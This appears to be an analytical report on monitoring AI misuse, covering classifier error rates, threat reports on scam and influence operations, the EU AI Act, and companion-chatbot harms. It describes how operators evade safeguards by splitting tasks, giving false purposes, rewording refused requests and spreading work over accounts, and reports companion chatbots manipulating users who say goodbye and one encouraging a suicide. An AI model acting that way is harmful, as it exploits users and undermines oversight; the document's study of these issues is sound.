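Human reviewers cannot read everything, so they depend on classifiers to flag the right conversations. That is difficult when violations are rare. Suppose a company screens 100 million conversations, and one in 10,000 breaks its rule against manipulation. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the conversations that comply. These figures are invented, but a classifier this good would be an achievement for a category as vague as manipulation.

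- Violations: 10,000, of which the classifier flags 9,000.
- Innocent conversations: 99,990,000, of which it flags 999,900.
- Precision: 9,000 / (9,000 + 999,900) = 0.9%.

The classifier labels 99% of conversations correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong. At two minutes per flag, checking them would take about 33,600 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 20 people.

The obvious remedy is to send the flagged conversations through another check. If this check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it keeps 90% of the 9,000 real violations, or 8,100, and only 1% of the false flags, or about 10,000. Precision rises to 45%, and reviewers need about 600 hours, but the system now misses 1,900 violations instead of 1,000.

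Real checks rarely have unrelated errors. Both usually read the same text, and the same team may have written the instructions or labelled the training examples for both. A novelist's dialogue for a con artist is likely to fool the two of them alike. So is a message from someone who pastes in a manipulative sales pitch and asks whether it is a scam. Suppose, then, that the later check confirms 95% of the real violations but also 30% of the false flags:

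| Screening of 100 million conversations | Violations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Plus a check with unrelated errors | 8,100 | about 10,000 | 45% |
| Plus a check that shares many errors | 8,550 | about 300,000 | 2.8% |

Having a second language model review the same transcript may therefore achieve little. The later check needs different evidence, such as the system prompt, the actual terms of a loan, or a contract showing that a suspicious email is part of a training exercise.

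One published figure suggests that the invented violation rate is not too low. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that the company examined 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002%, or one in 50,000, broke its election rules. At this rate, the two-stage system with unrelated errors would flag 1,620 violations and still about 10,000 innocent conversations, for a precision of 14%. The estimate is rough. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents only about five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be a third as high or twice as high. The model that sorted the conversations could also have misclassified several of the five.

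The companies disclose much less about their errors. In its April update, Anthropic says it uses automated classifiers and a threat intelligence team, and gives scores for how its models answer test prompts. Neither the update nor the two usage policies include a false positive rate or precision for the classifiers. Outside researchers have had some access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies of Claude's use. But the groups received only aggregate results, and Anthropic removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. These limits are understandable, but they mean the groups could not have used the data to work out how much the safeguards miss.

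Totals of bans and appeals cannot replace these error rates. Suppose a company bans 1,000 users, 100 of them appeal and 10 win. Between 1% and 91% of the bans could have been mistakes, because nobody re-examined the 900 that were not appealed. Many wrongly banned users will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. To estimate precision, the company would need people who took no part in the original decisions to review a random sample of bans.

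Estimating how many violations the classifier misses is even harder, including for the company itself. In the example, 1,000 violations remain among almost 99 million unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 99,000 conversations, on average, to find one. Planting test conversations with known violations takes much less work, but it only measures how well the system catches tricks that the company's own staff thought of.

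### Judging accounts over time

A company can reduce false alarms by counting flags for each account before anyone reviews it. With the same classifier, an innocent account with 100 conversations would collect one flag on average, while a business account that breaks the rule in 20 of its 100 conversations would collect about 19. If reviewers opened a case only at ten flags, they would catch almost every such business, and fewer than one in ten million innocent accounts would reach ten flags.

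Storing an account's conversations together also exposes false deadlines. If the bank tells customers on 60 different nights that the same offer "ends tonight," a program can detect the false deadline without judging anyone's tone.

The calculation again assumes that errors are unrelated, but an account's conversations resemble one another. A firm that runs phishing exercises will be flagged nearly every time, and so might a crime writer or a charity that helps scam victims. Counting by account removes most random mistakes but concentrates the systematic ones on a few customers whose work is unusual but lawful. Those customers need a way to explain their work once and have the explanation kept on file.

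A violator can spread the conversations over many accounts so that no account reaches the limit. Anthropic's policy forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts or returning under a new account after a ban. To enforce this, the company has to link accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar prompts, which requires still more information about its users.

### What the companies do not see

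Linking conversations requires storing them, and many businesses do not allow that. Banks and hospitals in particular have asked for zero data retention, which means the AI company analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. A live classifier can still block a single message, but nobody can later find out that the same deadline appeared on 60 nights.

In 2026, Anthropic limited zero data retention for its most capable models. It said that people could use some of the models' capabilities for malicious as well as benign purposes, and that it wanted to look for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rules apply even to customers who reach the models through another company's cloud. After consulting more than 100 customers, the company announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), under which the customer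 stores the logs in its own cloud account and Anthropic's automated systems check them there. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers have zero retention on some of these models. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy*.

Under Anthropic's scheme, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This works well for one danger Anthropic describes, the use of a company's stolen login details, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. But if the customer is itself manipulating people, the alert goes to the business responsible. The software firm could ignore an alert that its chatbot was inventing deadlines. It could no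 longer claim that it didn't know, however, so an investigator should ask for the alerts as well as the conversations.

The published studies have a similar gap. The three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot worked only with conversations from consumer accounts, not from its business plans or from companies that build products on its models. The midterm analysis also covers only Claude.ai, the consumer app. Neither would include a chatbot that a bank offers its customers, although a person in debt is most likely to encounter an AI pursuing a seller's goals in that kind of product.

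A business that loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can run its prompts on a downloadable model, where no provider monitors the traffic. The model's training would then be the only safeguard, and the open models that Jiang and colleagues tested often followed a seller's instruction.

AI companies usually see a social score but not its consequences. Suppose a city sends a model notes on each resident and asks for a reliability rating from 1 to 10. The notes and the rating pass through the company's servers, but the company has no access to the caseworker or database that determine whether a resident rated 3 loses a benefit. It also would not know whether the city had informed residents, as Anthropic's rule requires, or whether the notes came from an unrelated context, which is a factor under the Act.

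A careful city could reveal even less by asking the model once to write a program that computes ratings from library fines and late bills, then running the program on its own computers. The company would see only a short conversation about code that looks like many other requests for statistical software. Sometimes the purpose is clear from the request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that asked ChatGPT for proposals for large-scale social media monitoring. The company can refuse to write such a proposal and ban the account, but it cannot tell whether anyone builds the system by other means.

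### The privacy objection

More storage, linking and review would close some of these gaps, but companies would also read more of what people tell their chatbots. According to the sheriff, the woman in Florida said afterwards that she used AI like a "diary". The sheriff concluded that users are "never truly anonymous". Few people would object to a company reporting a threat to shoot someone, but people also tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and failing marriages. If they expect a stranger to read these conversations, some will stop asking for help. In the example above, about 10,000 innocent conversations reach human reviewers even under the most favourable assumptions, and conversations about manipulation are likely to be among the more intimate.

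Anthropic replies that much of its analysis never exposes a conversation to anyone. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the results of the research pilot, and they could not identify any users. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size. The test is good evidence that publishing the clusters was safe, but it does not answer the objection to human review. The specialists worked as outsiders with published material, and Anthropic excluded its own handling of user data from the test.

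Another reply is that more data leads to fewer intrusions. When Anthropic asked consumers in August 2025 to share their chats for training, with storage for up to five years, it said this would make its detection systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations" (Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025)). Halving the false positive rate in the example would prevent about 500,000 innocent conversations from being flagged. However, Anthropic's announcement does not give the size of the improvement, and the people who agree to share their chats probably include few who are planning a scam. A classifier trained on the shared data would therefore learn more about harmless conversations than about harmful ones, though that may be enough to reduce false alarms.

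The objection is stronger against reading consumers' chats to look for manipulation, where flags are often wrong and the transcript seldom settles whether anyone was misled, than against monitoring for threats to life, where a single message can justify action and delay may be fatal. For products like the budgeting chatbot, it would be less intrusive to start with the system prompt, which the business wrote and which usually contains no private information from customers. One prompt may also govern thousands of conversations. A company could screen new and changed prompts for sales goals, run its own test conversations on the suspicious ones, and open customers' conversations only if the tests fail. This would also fit the European Commission's warning against general monitoring of deployers. It would miss a business whose software inserts sales pressure into the user's side of the conversation,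 or one whose prompt contains nothing worse than "recommend the consolidation loan".

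## Scams and influence campaigns found on AI platforms

Unlike a bank that uses a system prompt to tell its chatbot to sell a loan, scammers and covert propagandists often keep their aim out of the prompt. They ask for translations, profile texts and help with office paperwork. Most public knowledge of how they use AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. OpenAI began publishing such reports in early 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

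### A scam network in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely came from Cambodia, probably from around Poipet, a border city known for its scam compounds. The network ran several frauds at once. Some members used a dating persona to win a person's trust, then pitched a fake investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as police and demanded fines for invented crimes.

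The scammers asked ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets, and to produce advertisements and forge images of documents such as passports and legal notices. They also used it for administration, including staff announcements and records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Criminal groups in the region are known to trap people in this work, so some of the users OpenAI banned may have been victims themselves.

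OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. It has not published what the lead contained, but a messaging service can see things that an AI company cannot, such as one account writing to hundreds of strangers, some of whom complain. OpenAI banned the accounts and took steps to keep the users from returning. It also gave other companies and the authorities indicators, which are details such as account names and web addresses that help them recognise the same operation.

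Judging by the scammers' own messages, the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, and individual victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify those losses, and the total is unknown.

### A campaign against a Japanese politician

The political case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the six-part plan, which included negative comments online, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings.

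At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six themes but left out Inner Mongolia. The operators had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Their report listed the hashtags they had launched, and OpenAI's investigators found one of them on several websites from late October, next to memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

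The user exposed the operation by asking ChatGPT to edit a status report about it. Other status reports from the same account described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province alone. OpenAI banned the account.

The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. No video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that social media companies removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms across all its campaigns. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

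### Why single requests look innocent

A man writing to his fiancée abroad and a scam worker running six dating profiles might submit identical requests to translate an affectionate message. Translation was also the most common request in another case from OpenAI's February report, in which scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar uses by networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

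Political requests are just as ambiguous. A Kenyan user had Claude write posts in batches of 50, many praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. A minister's press office might ask for the same thing. The user deceived people by making the posts look like the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens, and much of that happened on a social network Anthropic does not run.

In some operations, the AI writes little of the propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that worked through a fake research centre. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff did their research in good faith and apparently did not know who employed them. A judge that counts manipulative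 cues would find few in an honest article that a front organisation publishes.

Investigators therefore look for regularities across many requests and accounts. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites, which posed as independent local newsrooms, to one account linked to a French advertising agency. The sites used the same hosting, and the prompts all specified the same article format. On one day the sites published almost identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, though any one of those stories alone could have passed for ordinary partisan journalism.

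Outside tips shrink the group that investigators have to search, so a clue that is useless across a whole platform can become strong evidence. In an invented example, an AI company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to a scam network. Half of the scam accounts are used to translate affectionate messages for several senders, but so are one in 200 of the other accounts, some of which belong to translators. That sign alone would flag 50 scam accounts and about 50,000 innocent ones. If a tip from a messaging service narrows the search to 200 accounts that include the whole network, the same sign flags the same 50 scam accounts and, on average, fewer than one innocent account.

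Companies can find influence operations without outside tips. Of the nine in Anthropic's September report, the company found seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It found the other two after tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic said it had earlier found an influence-for-hire network by combining classifiers with Clio, its tool for analysing conversations in bulk.

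### How malicious users avoid detection

Some operators divide their work into parts that are harmless on their own, though not necessarily to deceive anyone. Date Bait, a romance scam in OpenAI's February report, had separate teams for finding targets, greeting them and supervising staff, so its requests reached ChatGPT in pieces.

Some users give a false purpose. Anthropic banned an account behind a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform claimed to be a defence against disinformation, which was hard to dismiss from the text alone because people who fight disinformation also study fake accounts and collect false stories. Rewording a refused request also sometimes gets it past a filter.

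A third method is to spread the work over many accounts or several companies. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. He also had Claude write image descriptions, which he probably used in another company's image generator. A Russian user writing propaganda for African audiences combined text from ChatGPT with images that appeared to come from Google's Gemini. When a campaign uses several companies' tools, each company has only part of the evidence, which is the main reason for sharing indicators.

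Finally, operators can run open-weight models on their own computers, which leaves detection to the social networks, banks and messaging services they still need. The user behind the Takaichi campaign described teams using the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

### Does a ban stop an operation or move it?

The Takaichi campaign is the clearest published case of displacement, although it was caused by a refusal rather than a ban. OpenAI learned that the campaign went ahead only because the user returned with documents about it. If OpenAI had banned the account on the day of the refusal, it might have counted the campaign as prevented. An operator who moves elsewhere for good leaves no such evidence, so companies' records probably understate displacement.

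Banned operators also return. OpenAI's June and October 2025 reports each include one influence operation that OpenAI labels as recidivist. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about recidivist activity on ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found the operation on Claude. The operator may have switched to Claude after a ban, or may have been using both services all along.

There is some evidence that operators lose something by moving to another model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in every country, and Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators have disguised their location to get access. This suggests that the models they could use freely were less useful to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China. One used ChatGPT to stir up opposition to American data centres, and the other criticised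 American technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI does not know why they chose an American model over a Chinese one. Scammers probably lose less by moving, since many programs can translate a chat message well enough.

Banning an operation from an AI platform also leaves its social media audience in place. In one case from OpenAI's February report, a Russian network generated seven posts for X with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them online. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827. Since both posts came from the same prompt, the difference in followers probably explains most of the difference in views.

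The companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Most of the campaigns in their published cases stayed in the lower categories, and those that spread further usually had a broadcaster or news outlets to carry their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case between these two groups, in which an institute stocked its website with copied academic articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports the highest rating, which went to the Russian campaign in Latin America.

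| Category | Operation | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts praising a Kenyan minister (Anthropic) | No real audience found |
| 2 | French agency's fake news sites (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles, little engagement |
| 3 | Fake institute run from Russia (OpenAI) | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| 4 | Russian operator in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station |
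| 5 | Fake research centre in Latin America (Bot Mutiny) | News outlets repeated false stories, according to the operators |

If distribution matters more than writing, the indicators an AI company shares may do more good than the ban. A social network can use them to remove the accounts that have followers, and a bank can use them to stop payments.

All of this evidence is biased, because companies can report only the operations they catch, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic says its cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The operators in these reports were often careless. Several Iranians repeatedly named their own institutions in their conversations with Claude, and a few users in the Date Bait network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. More careful operators may reach larger audiences and never appear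 in a report.

The low reach could also partly reflect early detection, since Anthropic sometimes finds an operation before it has built an audience. Much of the evidence on impact comes from the operators, who had reason to impress their superiors, and Anthropic says it cannot see what happens once the content is live. The reports do not compare a network's activity before and after a ban. WhatsApp could do this for scams by counting complaints about a network's phone numbers in the weeks before and after a ban, and comparing them with complaints about networks that no AI company had banned. It is reasonable to assume that bans delay and inconvenience operators, but without such figures there is little basis for saying how often bans stop them.

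### Scams under Article 5

In its May 2026 review of the banned practices, the European Commission concluded that AI systems "intended for facilitating scams and financial fraud" may fall under points (a) and (b) if all the conditions are met. These include significant financial harm and a plausible causal link between that harm and the use of the AI system. Its example is a deepfake that impersonates a family member. The Commission set no minimum loss and plans to follow how member states interpret "significant".

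Date Bait contained a system that fits this description well. The network advertised a dating service to Indonesian men. The ads led to a chatbot, instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, that sent the men to Telegram. Scammers there used ChatGPT and some automation to press them to pay for a series of "tasks". If the network had targeted men in Germany instead, its location in Cambodia would not have protected the scammers, because the Act can apply to operators outside the EU when people inside it receive a system's output.

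The chatbot's instructions would prove the deceptive technique, and the network would be both provider and deployer because it built and used the chatbot. The daily reports that the scammers had ChatGPT draw up would be unusually good proof of likely harm, because they gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. The causal link is weaker, because the chatbot only greeted the men and others took the money. But the chatbot did bring the victims into the scam, and the Commission asks only for a plausible link.

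It is harder to tell whether point (a) covers the Poipet network. Point (a) applies to an AI system that "deploys" deceptive techniques, but ChatGPT often translated lies that people had composed, and a court might decide that translating a lie is not deploying it. The scammers could also argue that ChatGPT made no difference to the loss because another translation program would have served equally well. An authority could answer that fluent messages are more convincing, but to show this it would need to know which messages a victim received and why they paid. The case would be stronger where ChatGPT composed the deceptive message itself, as it sometimes did.

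ChatGPT is not intended for fraud, and OpenAI's policies forbid it. The Commission's guidelines still expect safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could hardly call scams unforeseeable after publishing reports on them. Any dispute would be about whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI cannot block every translation of an affectionate message without harming many honest users, so an authority would have to look at its conduct instead, such as how quickly it acted on tips and how many banned users got back in. Both sides could use the threat reports as evidence, since they show that OpenAI knows about scams and acts against them.

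The purpose of a tool built for fraud, such as the romance scam bot in Anthropic (2025), is evident from the product. An authority could order it off the market without taking anything useful away from other people, but would have difficulty finding the seller and collecting a fine. Fraud is already a crime, and a gang that ignores criminal law is unlikely to comply with the AI Act. Article 5 probably has more influence on the legitimate companies whose models, hosting and advertising the gang uses.

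Political campaigns fit the ban less easily. The Commission accepts that some disinformation systems may fall under points (a) or (b), but it also refers to other laws, including the Digital Services Act and the EU's rules on political advertising. It did not think that AI-generated personas used for political messages met the threshold for a new ban. Even if the Takaichi campaign had targeted a European politician, an authority would struggle to show that videos with four views were likely to distort anyone's decision, or that a changed opinion amounted to significant harm. The harassment of dissidents described by the same user comes closer to fitting the ban. Some dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up, which could count as a distorted decision, and the psychological harm could be serious. But an authority would have to establish what part AI played, and the operators also used fake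 complaints to social networks, forged documents and posters near the homes of critics' families.

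## Companion chatbots and the exploitation of vulnerable users

A companion chatbot, which people talk to as a friend or partner, can do harm without anyone planning it. Suppose a user writes that she has had a bad day, and the chatbot replies, "I'm always here for you. You can tell me anything." A student who chats for ten minutes before meeting friends may simply enjoy that reply, but a 14-year-old who has stopped sleeping and confides in nobody else may stay up another night because of it.

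Point (b) of Article 5, the ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, depends on that difference. The two replies are identical, so a filter that receives only the text cannot distinguish them without an estimate of who is vulnerable. The European Commission's examples, as summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, are easier to detect. One is a toy that urges children to complete increasingly risky challenges, and another is a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. In both, the problem is visible in the output itself.

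Estimating vulnerability also creates a risk, because a company could take a model that identifies lonely teenagers for their protection and use it to sell to them. It therefore makes sense to start with chatbot behaviour that a company could remove for all users without knowing anything about them.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

One such behaviour occurs when people try to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

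The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed it would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

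The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but a language model played the users.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose a goodbye from a short menu and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

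| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained the effect of the last reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups, but enjoyment explained none of them. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person.

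In absolute terms, the "up to 14×" increase in engagement that the study reports for such replies is about three more messages and 80 more seconds. The most effective reply promises information but withholds it, so users who ask for it may just be having an ordinary conversation. The participants were paid adults in a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot. A follow-up with 1,160 people found the same effect after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, but did not test relationships that last for months. The research included no minors and did not measure harm. De Freitas and colleagues connect these tactics to the AI Act's ban, but a minute and a half of unwanted chat is far from significant harm, unless it recurs night after night and deprives someone of sleep they need.

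User complaints would not reliably expose the problem. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. The clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people in the conversation longest, did not, although participants rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

A technical control could work unusually well for farewells. A company can detect many of them with a list of expressions, and a judge then has to assess only the chatbot's next reply, which is a narrower task than DarkBench's test for user retention. The company can require the chatbot to simply say goodbye to all users, because hardly anyone loses anything when it does.

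### Attachment over weeks and months

Warmth itself is harder to regulate because it may do some good. De Freitas and others found that AI companions can reduce loneliness. In December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published longer, randomised trials with 3,532 people, in which they adjusted a language model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month of heavy use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

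Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a familiar pattern in addiction. Moderately relationship-seeking models also produced the most attachment, so a filter that removed only the most effusive replies could miss the ones that create the most attachment. The trials show a risk of dependence in ordinary users, but not how often companions contribute to serious harm, which is probably too rare to appear in a study of a few thousand people.

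Evidence of serious harm comes mostly from individual deaths. In 2023, a Belgian man who was deeply anxious about climate change killed himself after about six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on the Chai app. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) reports that the chatbot had encouraged him to die and meet it in heaven. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that without those conversations he would still be alive.

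Even this transcript might not bring the case under point (b). He was an adult, and an authority would have to show that his anxiety amounted to a disability or that the chatbot exploited another listed vulnerability. Point (a) would be the more likely ground today. Under either point, the company could argue that his despair came before the conversations. Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up through long conversations in which each exchange seems insignificant. The Act does recognise cumulative harm, so the main difficulty is proving it. An investigator would need weeks of messages and some idea of how the person would have fared without them.

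### Character.AI, from the first lawsuit to the sale

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or design their own. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicide and held sexualised conversations with him. She also argued for strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a dangerous product even if the company was not careless.

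eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day she sued, Character.AI announced changes meant to block minors from sexual dialogue. The company also added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. More families sued over sexual content, self-harm, violence and suicide.

In October 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them in late November, while still letting minors create stories and videos. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In giving this reason, the company accepted that a conversation may harm a child even if it contains no forbidden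 sentences.

Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project has supported families suing the company, objected that adults are susceptible too. The farewell study supports her, since adults also stayed longer. She told Bloomberg Law, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, that the age limit did not change the incentives behind the design. A ban for minors also works only if the company can identify them. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company despite the new limit, alleging that it lacked effective age verification, parental controls and adequate content filtering.

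Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's. They settled before any court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death, so the cases offer little guidance on what would prove causation.

On 12 October 2026 Character.ai announced that it was entering bankruptcy, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company's own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy therefore does not establish that liability for harm drove a dangerous product off the market.

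The product is not leaving the market either. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts or data from users under 18. That promise, too, depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling user data, and that the standard sale contract offered to bidders included none of them.

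### Italy's case against Replika

In February 2023, two years before the AI Act's bans applied, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were children. The Garante cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, but its legal ground was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a valid reason for using personal data. Luka could not rely on a contract with children as that reason, because children in Italy generally cannot enter into one.

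In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for its data processing, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking ages at the time of the 2023 order. It also found that the age check Luka had since introduced was still deficient. An inspector can establish all of this from the documents and the sign-up screen.

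This route is quicker than proving exploitation, but it addresses less of the problem. A companion app with a sound legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a working age check could still plead with users to stay every time they say goodbye.

### Estimating a user's age

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, which a child can invent. Character.AI's later system starts with account data. Users wrongly treated as minors can submit a selfie, and an identity document if the selfie check fails, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). ChatGPT also estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, including how old the account is, when the user is usually active and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers.

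Published error rates are incomplete. OpenAI's age-detection system took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that could give 12 million teenagers adult access. Adults have complained of being taken for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* gives no rate for this error. Without both rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the system is inaccurate or just set to lean towards classifying users as adults.

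Software that estimates age from a face has undergone more independent testing. Biometric Update reports that an Australian government trial found results were least certain for people within two or three years of the age limit. With a minimum age of 13, the systems wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose chair resigned from the trial's advisory board, argues that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's favourable claims.

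Companies can reduce mistakes near the age limit by setting a higher cut-off, much as some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. In tests by NIST, the US standards institute, the best software let through only about 1.7% of underage people at a cut-off of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A higher cut-off also flags more adults as possibly underage.

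A hypothetical service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are 16, 300,000 are 20 and 600,000 are 30. Its age estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. It treats anyone whose estimated age is below a cut-off as a minor.

| Cut-off | 16-year-olds treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25,200 | 75,800 |
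| 21 | 4,800 | 190,000 |
| 25 | 135 | 314,300 |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 21 protects about 20,400 more teenagers and misclassifies about 114,200 more adults, or between five and six for each teenager. Raising it from 21 to 25 misclassifies about 27 more adults for each additional teenager protected. Whether a higher cut-off is worthwhile depends on what misclassified adults lose. On ChatGPT they mainly lose access to certain kinds of content, whereas on Character.AI they lose the whole conversation, possibly with a companion of several years.

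Most of these adults can correct the mistake only by submitting a selfie or an identity document. Critics object that a measure to protect vulnerable people collects sensitive data from everyone near the cut-off. Estimating age from behaviour requires no documents, but the company must profile all its users.

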